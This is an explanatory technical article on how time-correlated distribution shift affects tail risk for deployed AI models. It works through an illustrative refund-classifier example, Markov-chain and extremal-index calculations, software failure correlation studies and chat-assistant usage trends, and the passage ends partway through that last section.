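# Temporally correlated distribution shift and the risk of severe AI model failure

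## Drift, autocorrelation and tail risk: the basic ideas

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test an AI model and the data the model receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time while the model is in use. Conditions rarely change completely from one week to the next, so a model that receives unfamiliar data this week will probably receive more of it next week. This persistence affects how likely the model is to fail badly and how long a failure lasts.

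Suppose a retailer uses a language model to read customers' messages and decide which ones deserve a refund. Before launch, the company tests the model on a random sample of last year's messages and finds errors in 3 percent of them. The model is frozen, meaning its parameters do not change after deployment. But the messages change as the retailer opens in a second country, a supplier ships a faulty batch of kettles, and management shortens the return period in spring. These changes happen at different times, and most last longer than a week. The 3 percent error rate still describes last year's messages, but it is much harder to say what it implies for the worst month of this year.

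### Three kinds of shift

Write X for an input (a message) and Y for the right answer (refund or no refund).

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the rule that links inputs to right answers, P(Y|X), stays the same. Customers in the second country use different idioms and write about different goods, but the same facts still justify the same refund. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in P(X) between two times, and "pure" covariate drift for cases in which P(Y|X) stays the same.

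Label shift is a change in how often each answer is correct, P(Y), while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. After the faulty kettles, more customers deserve refunds, but messages from customers who deserve them read much as before. Label shift also occurs in medical diagnosis when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Under the new returns policy, the same message that deserved a refund in February deserves a refusal in May. Nobody can detect this change from the incoming messages alone. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls it concept shift and gives the extreme example of every "cat" label becoming "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same.

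*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that researchers who work on data streams often call every kind of change concept drift. The term is more useful in its narrow sense, a change in the rule linking inputs to answers, because such a change calls for new labels and a change in the inputs alone may not. In practice, the kinds of change also mix. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, count any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and answers between two times as shift, and allow all three kinds to occur together.

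### Windows, runs and tails

A window is a fixed stretch of deployment, such as a day, a week or a year, over which someone measures performance. Rahman and Tabassum's study of loans uses a year, and the retailer uses a week. A weekly average can hide a bad day, just as a yearly one can hide a bad month.

Each window has a task mix, which is the share of the model's use that goes to each kind of task. Suppose the model errs on 2 percent of messages about clothes and 10 percent of messages about electrical goods. Its overall error rate is 2 percent in a week when all the messages are about clothes, and 6 percent in a week when half are about clothes and half about electrical goods, even though its error rate on each kind of message hasn't changed.

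Autocorrelation is the correlation of a quantity with its own earlier values. If $x_t$ is the error rate in window $t$, $\bar{x}$ its average and $T$ the number of windows, the lag-one autocorrelation, which compares each window with the one before it, is

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t-1}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}.$$

When $r_1$ is positive, bad windows tend to follow bad windows. Suppose the error rate is 2 percent in nine of twelve weeks and 6 percent in the other three. If message volume is steady, the average is 3 percent, as in the retailer's test. $r_1$ is about 0.53 if the bad weeks are consecutive (weeks seven, eight and nine), and about −0.36 if they are weeks three, seven and eleven. It would be near zero for a long series of independent draws, though twelve weeks are too few to establish much.

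Computing $r_1$ requires an error rate for every window, which can only be measured on cases with known correct answers. These are often missing after launch. The US standards institute NIST (2026) lists the lack of such data and the difficulty of detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring deployed AI systems.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. The twelve error rates have positive skewness because most lie a little below the average and a few lie far above it. Shuffling the weeks changes the autocorrelation but not the skewness. Week-to-week changes can also be skewed, as when an error rate falls by a tenth of a point in most weeks and jumps by three points once a year, so that the rare large changes are in the harmful direction.

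A severe failure is a window, or a run of windows, in which errors or losses pass a stated threshold. If the retailer counts any week above 5 percent as a severe failure, the twelve weeks contain three in either order. If it instead requires three consecutive weeks above 5 percent, because that is when the complaints team can no longer cope, only the quarter with the bad weeks in a row contains a severe failure.

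Tail risk is the probability and size of outcomes far worse than the average. A common measure is a quantile. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat a model's risk, meaning its expected loss under given conditions, as a random quantity that varies with the conditions. They look for the smallest level that the risk stays at or below with probability α. Finance calls this level the value at risk. For the retailer's twelve weeks, it is 2 percent at α = 0.75 and 6 percent at α = 0.9. A quantile doesn't measure how far outcomes can exceed it, so the size of the worst outcomes has to be examined separately.

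### The independent-shift assumption

The same framework allows an exact statement of the assumption that persistence puts in doubt. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of inputs and right answers in window $t$. The independent-shift assumption holds that there is one fixed distribution $Q$ over possible conditions, and that $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ are independent draws from it. For any set $A$ of conditions,

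$$\Pr(P_{t+1}\in A \mid P_1,\ldots,P_t) = Q(A).$$

This contains two claims. The first is that $Q$ stays the same, so there is no trend. A task mix that shifts in one direction for years contradicts this. The second is that the draws are independent, so past windows don't help predict the next one. A bad period that persists from one window to the next contradicts this.

The assumption of independent shift allows conditions to change. A stricter assumption, that training, test and run-time data all come from the same distribution, rules this out. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call it the closed-world assumption. Independent shift improves on it and is reasonable in some settings. Eastwood and colleagues' examples include hospitals and wildlife cameras at different sites, which have no natural order.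 Weeks are ordered, so applying the assumption to them needs separate evidence.

### Where the assumption enters ordinary practice

Developers commonly set aside a random share of their data for testing. A random tenth of last year's messages includes some from nearly every week, and the rest of each week's messages are in the training data, so the model is never tested on a week unlike those it was trained on. The test result is a fair guide to next year only if next year's weeks come from the same distribution. Rahman and Tabassum cite the WILDS benchmark, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, as evidence that models validated on random splits can degrade substantially. Testing on a later period is better, but a single later year shows only one way the data could drift, and fifty-two weeks that resemble their neighbours carry less information about the tail than fifty-two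 independent weeks would.

Error bars come next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. For a share $\bar{s}$ of right answers on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n},$$

and a 95 percent confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side. The AI start-up Oumi put 4,326 questions from a standard benchmark to Google's search engine and checked the AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above the search results. As The Decoder reports in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 91 percent were correct in the later of two rounds. Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points and an interval of roughly 90 to 92 percent.

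That is a tight interval, but it covers only the luck of the draw among questions of this kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions, and the latter has wider intervals. Even so, "similar" is doing a lot of work if users start to ask about something else. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, split the error of an estimate into two parts:

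estimate − target = (estimate − average under the conditions sampled) + (average under the conditions sampled − target).

Ordinary confidence intervals cover only the sampling error in the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect of sampling under the wrong conditions. Collecting ten times as many messages from the same week would shrink the sampling error but would not reduce this effect.

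People can also assume independence without noticing when they multiply a failure rate by a volume. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) combines an accuracy of about nine in ten with more than 5 trillion Google searches a year, and reports Oumi's conclusion that the product gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so the figure is plausible if a good share of searches produce an Overview. The yearly total does not depend on independence, because an average rate times a volume gives the expected number of errors even if they cluster, provided the rate is right for the searches people actually make. But the hourly figure is only accurate throughout the year if errors are spread evenly, and a lasting change in what people search for would concentrate them in some weeks.

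### Three questions about risk

People who worry about bad windows may want to know quite different things.

- *How often is a window bad?* For the retailer the answer is three weeks in twelve, whatever their order. This share largely determines the yearly budget for putting mistakes right.
- *Is any window in a year bad?* This matters most if a contract imposes a penalty the moment a single week passes 5 percent.
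- *How long or costly is a bad spell?* A firm that can absorb one bad week from its reserves may not survive three in a row. Statisticians measure this bunching with the extremal index, a number between 0 and 1 whose inverse is the average size of a cluster of extreme values.

For a given share of bad weeks, autocorrelation can group them into longer spells. More years then have no bad week, but the spells that do occur are worse. Whether autocorrelation raises risk therefore depends on which risk is meant.

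Low volatility, meaning that performance varies little from window to window, does not rule out a long bad spell either. Rahman and Tabassum measure volatility as the average absolute change between consecutive windows. By this measure, the retailer's error rate has a volatility of 0.7 points a week when the bad weeks come in a row and 2.2 when they are scattered. The quarter with the long bad spell looks steadier because its error rate changes only twice. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (2026) similarly distinguishes between how much risk changes across consecutive blocks of time and how high it is.

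### Dependence at one moment

Errors can also be correlated across users within a single window. When the retailer shortens its returns period, every customer who writes that week about a slightly old purchase may get the wrong answer for the same reason. In Jeong and Rothenhäusler's model, all observations come from one randomly disturbed distribution, and the shared disturbance makes them correlated.

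Test questions can depend on each other too. Miller discusses DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, and allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. One could use the same correction with weeks in place of passages. It would account for correlation between customers in the same week, but it assumes that clusters are independent, which here is the independent-shift assumption again, so it would ignore any correlation between one week and the next.

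The two forms of dependence can occur separately. Fog can blind the sensors of every car in a fleet for a morning, while one worn sensor can give bad readings for months without affecting any other machine. A change that affects every user for a long time is worse than either of these.

### What the cases have to settle

A calculation can isolate the effect of order by keeping average conditions fixed and drawing them either independently or in runs. How much this effect matters in practice depends on whether real conditions come in runs, which is an empirical question. Chat assistants are a natural place to look, since their users and task mix may have drifted persistently in one direction. Forecasts of a language model's rarest failures start from a small sample of requests, so it is unclear how far an estimate of the tail carries over to a much larger and later stream.

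For loan default models and other frozen models, the question is how performance changes as they age, and whether it declines steadily or shifts abruptly. The gas sensor and road traffic cases test the natural guess that a bigger shift does more damage. Some image classifiers use test-time adaptation, meaning that they update themselves on the unlabelled data they receive, and tests on correlated data will show whether this remedy can itself cause failures. Prediction intervals come with a guaranteed long-run hit rate, and they test whether such a guarantee can hold on average while the misses cluster in time. Zillow's house buying and Waymo's cars in a power cut concern dependence at one moment, when a single change affects every house or every car.

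## A calculation: the same average conditions, drawn independently or in runs

Suppose that, on average, one week in twenty is bad for the retailer, meaning that the model's error rate exceeds 5 percent because something outside the model has changed. We can see the effect of persistence by comparing two patterns of weeks with this same average. In the independent version, every week is bad with probability 0.05, regardless of the week before. In the persistent version, a bad week is followed by another bad week with probability 0.8. All the retailer's numbers are illustrative, and none were measured on a real model.

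### One year in two versions

The persistent version is a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. It is also the simplest regime model: conditions stay in one regime, good or bad, until they switch. For bad weeks to keep their 5 percent share, switches into the bad regime must be as frequent as switches out of it. If $a$ is the chance that a bad week follows a good one,

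$$0.95\,a = 0.05\times 0.2, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{95} \approx 0.0105.$$

Bad spells then last an average of five weeks, and good spells an average of 95. Suppose also that the year begins at an arbitrary point, so its first week is bad with probability 0.05.

The expected number of bad weeks is 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 in both versions, because expected values add up whether or not the weeks are independent. The distribution around that average differs between the two versions.

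In the independent version, the probability of a clean year, meaning one with no bad weeks, is $0.95^{52} \approx 0.069$, so the chance of at least one bad week is about 93 percent. In the persistent version, a clean year requires a good first week and then 51 weeks without a switch. The probability of this is $0.95 \times (94/95)^{51} \approx 0.554$, so the chance of at least one bad week is only about 45 percent.

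Suppose the retailer can absorb three bad weeks in a row but not a fourth. In the independent version, a run of four or more can start in week 1, with probability $0.05^4$, or in any of the 48 weeks from 2 to 49, with probability $0.95 \times 0.05^4$ each. The total is about 0.03 percent. In the persistent version, the probabilities are $0.05 \times 0.8^3 = 0.0256$ for week 1 and $0.01 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.0051$ for each later week, where 0.01 is the chance of a good week followed by a bad one. Their sum, 0.27, is the expected number of such runs in a year. The chance of at least one is slightly lower because a few years contain two. Calculating it week by week gives 25 percent.

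The yearly count also becomes much less predictable. Its variance depends on the lag-one autocorrelation $r = 0.8 - 1/95 \approx 0.79$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = 0.05\times 0.95\left[52 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{51}(52-k)\,r^k\right] \approx 19.3.$$

The standard deviation is therefore 4.4 bad weeks. With $r = 0$, the sum is zero and the standard deviation is 1.6. Serving more customers would not narrow this spread, because a bad week affects all of them.

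The same formulas work for other degrees of persistence. Every row below has an average of 2.6 bad weeks a year.

| Chance that a bad week leads to another | Average bad spell (weeks) | At least one bad week in the year | Four or more in a row | Standard deviation of the yearly count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | 1.05 | 93% | 0.03% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 76% | 15% | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 25% | 4.4 |
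| 0.9 | 10 | 27% | 20% | 6.1 |

As persistence grows, the chance of at least one bad week falls steadily and the spread in the number of bad weeks rises steadily. The chance of four bad weeks in a row rises to a peak of about 25 percent, when the repeat probability is a little under 0.8, and then declines. With the average fixed, longer spells have to be rarer, and beyond a certain point their rarity matters more than their length. In the limit, conditions never change within a year, so one retailer in twenty has 52 bad weeks and the other nineteen have none.

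A retailer whose contract imposes a penalty for any single bad week should therefore prefer the persistent version, while one that would fail in the fourth bad week in a row should prefer the independent version. Persistence lowers the chance of at least one bad week only over periods that are short compared with the gap between spells. Over ten years, that chance is 99.6 percent in the persistent version and much the same in the independent one. The chance of a run of four or more bad weeks over those ten years is about 94 percent if bad weeks persist and about 0.3 percent if they are independent.

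### Clusters and the extremal index

Among years with at least one bad week, the independent version averages 2.8 bad weeks and the persistent version averages 5.8. The extremal index measures this clustering, and a theorem relates it to the worst value in a long record.

Let $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ be a sequence whose distribution stays the same over time, and let $M_n$ be the largest of the first $n$ values. Choose a threshold $u_n$ that rises with $n$, so that the expected number of values above it stays close to some number $\tau$. If the values were independent, the chance that none of them exceeds the threshold would approach $e^{-\tau}$. For dependent values, it often approaches

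$$\Pr(M_n \le u_n) \to e^{-\theta\tau}$$

for a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, named $\theta$ the extremal index and proved what it does to the maximum. Suppose that the maximum of $n$ independent draws from the same distribution stays below some level with a probability that tends to $p$. If $\theta$ is above zero, the maximum of the dependent sequence stays below that level with a probability that tends to $p^\theta$. In effect, $n$ dependent weeks offer only $\theta n$ separate chances of an extreme.

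A formula due to the statistician George O'Brien gives the index for the retailer's chain. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, state it as the limiting probability that, after one value above the threshold, no other follows in the stretch just after it. After a bad week, the next week is good with probability 0.2. Once it is good, a new bad spell could still begin soon, but that chance shrinks to nothing as bad spells become rarer. This leaves

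$$\theta = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2,$$

and the inverse, 5, is the average length of a bad spell in weeks.

Strictly, this requires a limit over a series of chains in which bad weeks become rarer while the 0.8 stays fixed, because a threshold can't keep rising for a quantity with only two values. *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) extends the index to some discrete distributions that Leadbetter's definition leaves out. Under broad assumptions, $1/\theta$ can be read as an average cluster size, but *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) notes a known counterexample.

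The independent version has a clean year with probability 0.069. Since $0.069^{0.2} \approx 0.587$, the theorem predicts a 41 percent chance of at least one bad week in a single year of the version with runs. The exact figure is 45 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 5 percent chance that the year starts during a bad spell, which matters less in a longer record.

Leadbetter also proved that the positions of clusters approach a Poisson process, the standard model of events that arrive at a steady average rate but at unpredictable times. The retailer would average 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52 clusters a year, or about one every two years. Čekanavičius and Vellaisamy (2010), in *Compound Poisson and signed compound Poisson approximations to the Markov binomial law*, approximate the total number of bad periods in a two-state chain by a Poisson number of clusters. The cluster lengths follow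 a geometric distribution, which means that each period in a cluster has the same chance of being the last. They suggest the model for power supply, where a bad period is an hour in which demand exceeds the available power. Their error bounds cover chains with a repeat probability of at most one half, so the approximation is only a guide for the retailer, whose repeat probability is 0.8. It gives a standard deviation of 4.8 bad weeks, compared with the exact 4.4.

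Very different mechanisms can have the same index. Leadbetter gives an example, due to the mathematician Laurens de Haan, that has no bad regime, only shocks that fade over time. Each shock shrinks by a constant factor every period after it strikes, and conditions at any time equal the largest of the shrunken past shocks. If the factor is 0.8 and the shocks follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, the index is again 0.2.

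### Autocorrelation does not fix the index

The retailer's chain has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.79, but another process with about the same autocorrelation can have clusters of a noticeably different size.

The standard model of a quantity that drifts and returns is the first-order autoregressive process. If $m$ is the long-run average, $\varphi$ a number between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon_t$ a fresh random shock each week, then

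$$x_t - m = \varphi\,(x_{t-1} - m) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Each week's departure from the average is a fraction $\varphi$ of the last one plus the new shock, and the lag-one autocorrelation is $\varphi$. Buriticá and colleagues give the extremal index for the absolute size of such a process when $m$ is zero. With normally distributed shocks, the index is 1, so the most extreme values come singly however large $\varphi$ is. With shocks from Student's t-distribution, whose tails are much heavier, the index is

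$$\theta = 1 - |\varphi|^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the distribution's number of degrees of freedom, and a smaller $\alpha$ means heavier tails. At $\varphi = 0.8$, the average cluster has 1.7 members for $\alpha = 4$, 2.8 for $\alpha = 2$ and 5 for $\alpha = 1$. The autocorrelation parameter is 0.8 in every case.

This is because extreme values arise differently under the two kinds of shock. With normal shocks, a very high value usually needs a high starting point and another upward shock. The following week the process falls back by a fifth of its height, which is a large drop compared with an ordinary shock when the process is very high. With heavy-tailed shocks, a single shock can carry the process so far over the threshold that it stays above it even after falling back for several weeks.

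A process with an extremal index of 1 can still produce plenty of runs at the thresholds people use in practice. In the normal process with $\varphi = 0.8$, if a threshold is exceeded in 5 percent of weeks, a week above it is followed by another about half the time. For a threshold exceeded in one week in a thousand, this happens about a quarter of the time, and the proportion approaches zero only slowly as the threshold rises. A retailer that worries about its worst 5 percent of weeks would therefore do better to count runs at that threshold than to rely on the limit.

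### When the changes persist

So far, only the level of conditions has persisted. Changes in conditions can also persist, as when a product gains the same kind of new user month after month, with quite different consequences.

Suppose the retailer's error rate starts at 3 percent and moves up or down each week by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the weekly moves are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total after 52 weeks is $0.1 \times \sqrt{52} \approx 0.72$ points. A rise of three standard deviations, or 2.16 points, would bring the error rate to 5.16 percent. If the moves are normally distributed, the chance that the error rate ends the year at or above that level is 0.13 percent.

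Now let the weekly moves follow an autoregressive process with $\varphi = 0.8$, with the same mean and standard deviation as before. The variance of the yearly total grows by a factor of

$$\frac{52 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{51}(52-k)\,0.8^k}{52} = \frac{428}{52} \approx 8.2,$$

so its standard deviation is about 2.9 times as large, at 2.07 points. The rise of 2.16 points is now little more than one standard deviation, and its chance is about 15 percent. An event that an analyst would have expected once in 740 years has become one to expect every seven years or so.

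Unlike in the two-state example, where milder rises became less likely, a rise of at least any given size by the end of the year is now more likely than before. So is a fall of at least that size, because rises and falls are equally likely in the model. Persistent changes therefore make the error rate a year from now much harder to predict, but not higher on average.

The baseline in this comparison already breaks the independent-shift assumption. If weekly changes are independent, the error rate follows a random walk, in which each week's rate is the previous week's plus a new random step and nothing pulls it back. Its spread grows with the square root of time, without limit. With steps of 0.1 points, the standard deviation is 0.72 points after one year, 1.44 after four and 2.28 after ten. A random walk has no long-run share of bad weeks, so "5 percent of weeks are bad" has no fixed meaning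 for it. A real error rate must stay between 0 and 100 percent, so the random-walk model can only hold for a while.

An autoregressive level with the same weekly shocks varies far less. At $\varphi = 0.8$, its standard deviation settles at 0.17 points within a few months, so a rise of 2.16 points is almost impossible.

A year of data may not be enough to distinguish the random walk from an autoregressive level at $\varphi = 0.98$, which returns towards its average very slowly. If both start from the same place, their standard deviations after a year are 0.72 and 0.47 points, and a single year's record could easily have come from either. After ten years, the standard deviations are 2.28 and 0.50. An analyst who fits the wrong model may not notice until the forecast is badly wrong.

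### Skewness and when it fades

Positive skew, which the normal distribution lacks, can by itself raise the odds of an extreme week. For example, an exponential variable shifted to have mean zero and scaled to have standard deviation 1 has a skewness of 2, and it exceeds three standard deviations with probability $e^{-4}$, or 1.8 percent. A normal variable with the same mean and variance does so with probability 0.13 percent, so the extreme is almost fourteen times as likely under the skewed distribution.

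This gap mostly closes when many independent shocks add up. The skewness of a sum of $n$ independent shocks is the skewness of one shock divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so the total of 52 exponential shocks has a skewness of $2/\sqrt{52} \approx 0.28$. The total has about a 0.34 percent chance of exceeding its mean by more than three standard deviations, which is more than twice the chance for a normal distribution but far below the 1.8 percent for a single exponential shock.

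For persistent changes, an error rate with both skewness and persistence is no worse than the two effects suggest separately. If exponential shocks drive the autoregressive weekly moves, and the moves keep their standard deviation of 0.1 points, the yearly total again has a skewness of 0.28. The chance of a rise of 2.16 points is still about 15 percent, as with normal shocks. With persistence, that rise is only about one standard deviation from the mean, where so little skewness hardly changes the probability.

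In the two-state example, a single week is highly skewed, since most weeks are good and a few are bad. Over a year, the count of bad weeks has a skewness of 0.57 in the independent version and 2.4 in the persistent one, because the independent year averages over 52 separate draws, while the persistent year contains about half a bad spell on average. Skewness also fades in the persistent version, but that takes many spells, not just many weeks. After ten years, the skewness is 0.18 in the independent version and 0.79 in the persistent one.

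For the retailer, it matters whether harm comes from many small changes or a few episodes. If the error rate drifts because customers' wording changes slightly every week, the distribution of yearly totals will be close to symmetric, and a standard deviation describes it fairly well. If the errors come from faulty shipments that each take weeks to clear, a mean of 2.6 bad weeks and a standard deviation of 4.4 describe yearly totals poorly, because more than half of all years have no bad weeks and some have fifteen.

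### One shock, many alarms

Heavy tails also complicate what can be inferred from a run of extremes. Wang and Samorodnitsky (2025), in *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes*, study sequences in which each value is a weighted sum of random shocks. They assume short memory, which roughly means that each shock has a limited total effect. They define an extreme event as an average over $n$ consecutive values that is far from the true mean, and ask how many neighbouring averages are also extreme.

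The answer depends on how heavy the tails of the shocks are. When the tails are light, an extreme average usually happens because many shocks shift slightly in the same direction for a time, as if they came from a different distribution. Wang and Samorodnitsky call this the conspiracy principle. When the tails are heavy, following a power law, the catastrophe principle applies instead. Nearly all the shocks are ordinary, and a single enormous one causes the event. Wang and Samorodnitsky prove that, as $n$ grows, exactly one shock is responsible, and that it is equally likely to occur at any point in the window.

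The enormous shock remains in the average until the window, which is $n$ steps long, has moved past it, so the neighbouring averages are extreme too. If the shock lies a fraction $U$ of the way through the window, the averages stay extreme for about $Un$ steps forward and $(1-U)n$ steps back, so the cluster contains about $n$ extreme averages. With light tails, the cluster stays finite however long the window is.

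A retailer that watches a 52-week rolling average could therefore see it stay above an alarm level for about a year because of one disastrous week, even if conditions returned to normal straight afterwards. This is partly because consecutive rolling averages share most of their data. Under the conspiracy principle, a run of alarms means that something is still wrong, but under the catastrophe principle the cause may have gone months ago, and retraining the model on recent data would fix nothing. The retailer could usually tell which had happened by looking at the individual weeks.

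### Software that fails in runs

Software engineers faced this problem well before anyone deployed large language models. Conventional reliability models treat successive runs of a program as independent, each with the same chance of failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) reviews the reasons to doubt that runs are independent. A control program receives inputs that change gradually, like the temperature of a boiler, so once they enter a region that the program handles wrongly, they tend to stay there. The paper attributes two further reasons to Strigini (1996). A first failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely, and the program's surroundings can become steadily more stressful.

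Gradually changing inputs and worsening surroundings can make a frozen model's errors come in runs too.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, model successive software runs as a two-state chain like the retailer's. They find that the mean time between failures is shorter and more variable when failures cluster than when they are independent, and conclude that assuming independence gives optimistic estimates. This seems to contradict the two-state example, in which persistence lowered the chance of having any bad week.

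Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi fix the chance of a failure after a success, whereas the calculation here fixes the average share of bad weeks. When they raise the chance of a failure after a failure, the average failure rate rises too. For the retailer, they would compare the persistent version with an independent one in which every week has a 1/95 chance of being bad. Persistence then shortens the mean gap between bad weeks from 95 weeks to 20 and slightly raises the chance of at least one bad week in a year, from 42 to 45 percent. If the average is instead fixed at 5 percent, persistence leaves the mean gap at 20 weeks and lowers the chance of at least one bad week in a year from 93 to 45 percent.

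Both comparisons are valid. Fixing the average suits an analyst who knows the long-run failure rate but not the order in which failures occur. Fixing the chance of failure after a success suits one who knows how often runs of failures begin but has ignored how long they last. Anyone who hears that correlation makes software less reliable should ask which comparison is meant.

Correlation also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If bad weeks were independent and made up 5 percent of the total, the first year would have only a 7 percent chance of being clean, so a clean year would be good evidence that the true share is lower. In the persistent version, the chance is 55 percent, so a clean year is very weak evidence of a lower share. The retailer would need about 248 clean weeks, nearly five years, to get evidence as strong as one clean year provides under independence.

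Salako and Zhao take this further, using the most pessimistic starting beliefs that fit what an assessor is prepared to state. In one example, the assessor begins 75 percent confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and needs assurance that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, every success adds confidence. If the assessor allows for some positive correlation, confidence rises at first but then falls as the run of successes grows, because a very long run also fits a system whose outcomes are almost perfectly correlated. Such a system succeeds for a long time and may then fail for a long time. Confidence does not fall this way when the assessor has good reason to think that the software may contain no faults. Few people would claim this of a machine-learning model, and Salako and Zhao rule it out for self-driving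 software.

There is some direct evidence that failures come in runs. In *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009) ran existing collections of tests on real programs. On Indent, a tool that tidies the layout of code, 27 of 152 tests failed. The chance of failure was 0.41 after a failure and 0.13 after a success, and a two-state chain fitted the sequence well. For the compiler GCC, 158 of 2,424 tests failed, and the outcome depended on the three previous tests. The chance of failure was 0.04 after three successes and 0.68 after three failures. The retailer's chain could not represent that pattern, because each week in it depends only on the week before.

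For one version of a third program, an interpreter named Space, no chain with a memory of up to three tests fitted the results. Engineers had added the last 3,555 of its 13,555 tests to exercise particular parts of the code, and these tests produced long runs of failures. A chain with a short memory can misrepresent such runs because it gives every bad spell the same chance of ending each week, however long the spell has lasted.

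These figures come from test collections rather than records of ordinary use, so they do not measure how often the programs' users met runs of failures. The runs arose because developers had put similar tests next to each other. None of the programs carried anything over from one test to the next, and each test gave the same result wherever it stood in the sequence. When Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill shuffled the tests into random order, the number of failures stayed the same, but their statistical tests could no longer reject the hypothesis that the failures were independent. Shuffling a year of customers' messages before testing a model removes the runs in the same way.

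## Chat assistants: how their users and tasks have changed

A year of messages contains runs only if the way people use a model changes slowly. The largest public records of such change come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which classify large samples of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot conversations by topic and purpose. The mix of tasks has drifted for all three assistants, often in one direction for months at a time. The companies seldom publish failure rates for the same tasks, so working out the effect on risk requires some calculation.

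### The task mix and the overall failure rate

Let $w_{k,t}$ be the share of use that task $k$ takes in window $t$, and $f_k$ the chance that the model fails at that task. The overall failure rate is

$$R_t = \sum_k w_{k,t}\, f_k.$$

Suppose an assistant fails on 0.1 percent of simple questions, 0.5 percent of writing tasks and 4 percent of long technical jobs. Like the retailer's figures, these rates are illustrative. If the three tasks make up 60, 35 and 5 percent of use, the overall failure rate is 0.06 + 0.175 + 0.2, or about 0.44 percent. If the shares become 45, 35 and 20 percent, it is 0.045 + 0.175 + 0.8, or 1.02 percent. The rate more than doubles, with no change to the model, because fifteen percentage points of use have moved from simple questions to long technical jobs.

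If each $f_k$ stays fixed, any persistence in the overall rate comes from the shares. With two tasks, the overall rate has the same autocorrelation as either share. With more than two, changes in some shares can cancel the effect of changes in others on the overall rate.

The timing of the move matters as much as its size. Suppose any week with an overall rate above 0.8 percent counts as a severe failure. If the fifteen points move steadily over a year, the rate passes 0.8 percent in the eighth month, and every later week is a severe failure until something changes. If a product launch moves them overnight, the severe failures start at once. But if the riskier mix appears only at weekends, and traffic is the same every day, the weekly rate is 0.60 percent and no week is a severe failure.

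### Trends in users and tasks

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model classified one message from each, so that no researcher read any messages. The mix of topics changed a good deal in a year.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
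|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

Work messages fell from 47 to 27 percent of all messages between June 2024 and June 2025. But total use grew almost sixfold, so the number of work messages that could go wrong more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

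Claude's use has changed in the same way. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, compared a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations, while the share for the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent. Anthropic links this partly to an influx of casual new users.

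The users have changed too. In ChatGPT's first few months, about 80 percent of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 the share was 48 percent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names made up over half and that their share was still growing. Among adults who gave their age, those under 26 sent 46 percent of messages. ChatGPT has grown fastest in countries with incomes of roughly $10,000 to $40,000 per person, and in the second quarter of 2026 OpenAI found that countries with low adoption were still catching up. For Claude, the gap between countries widened slightly, with the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, rising from 45 to 48 percent.

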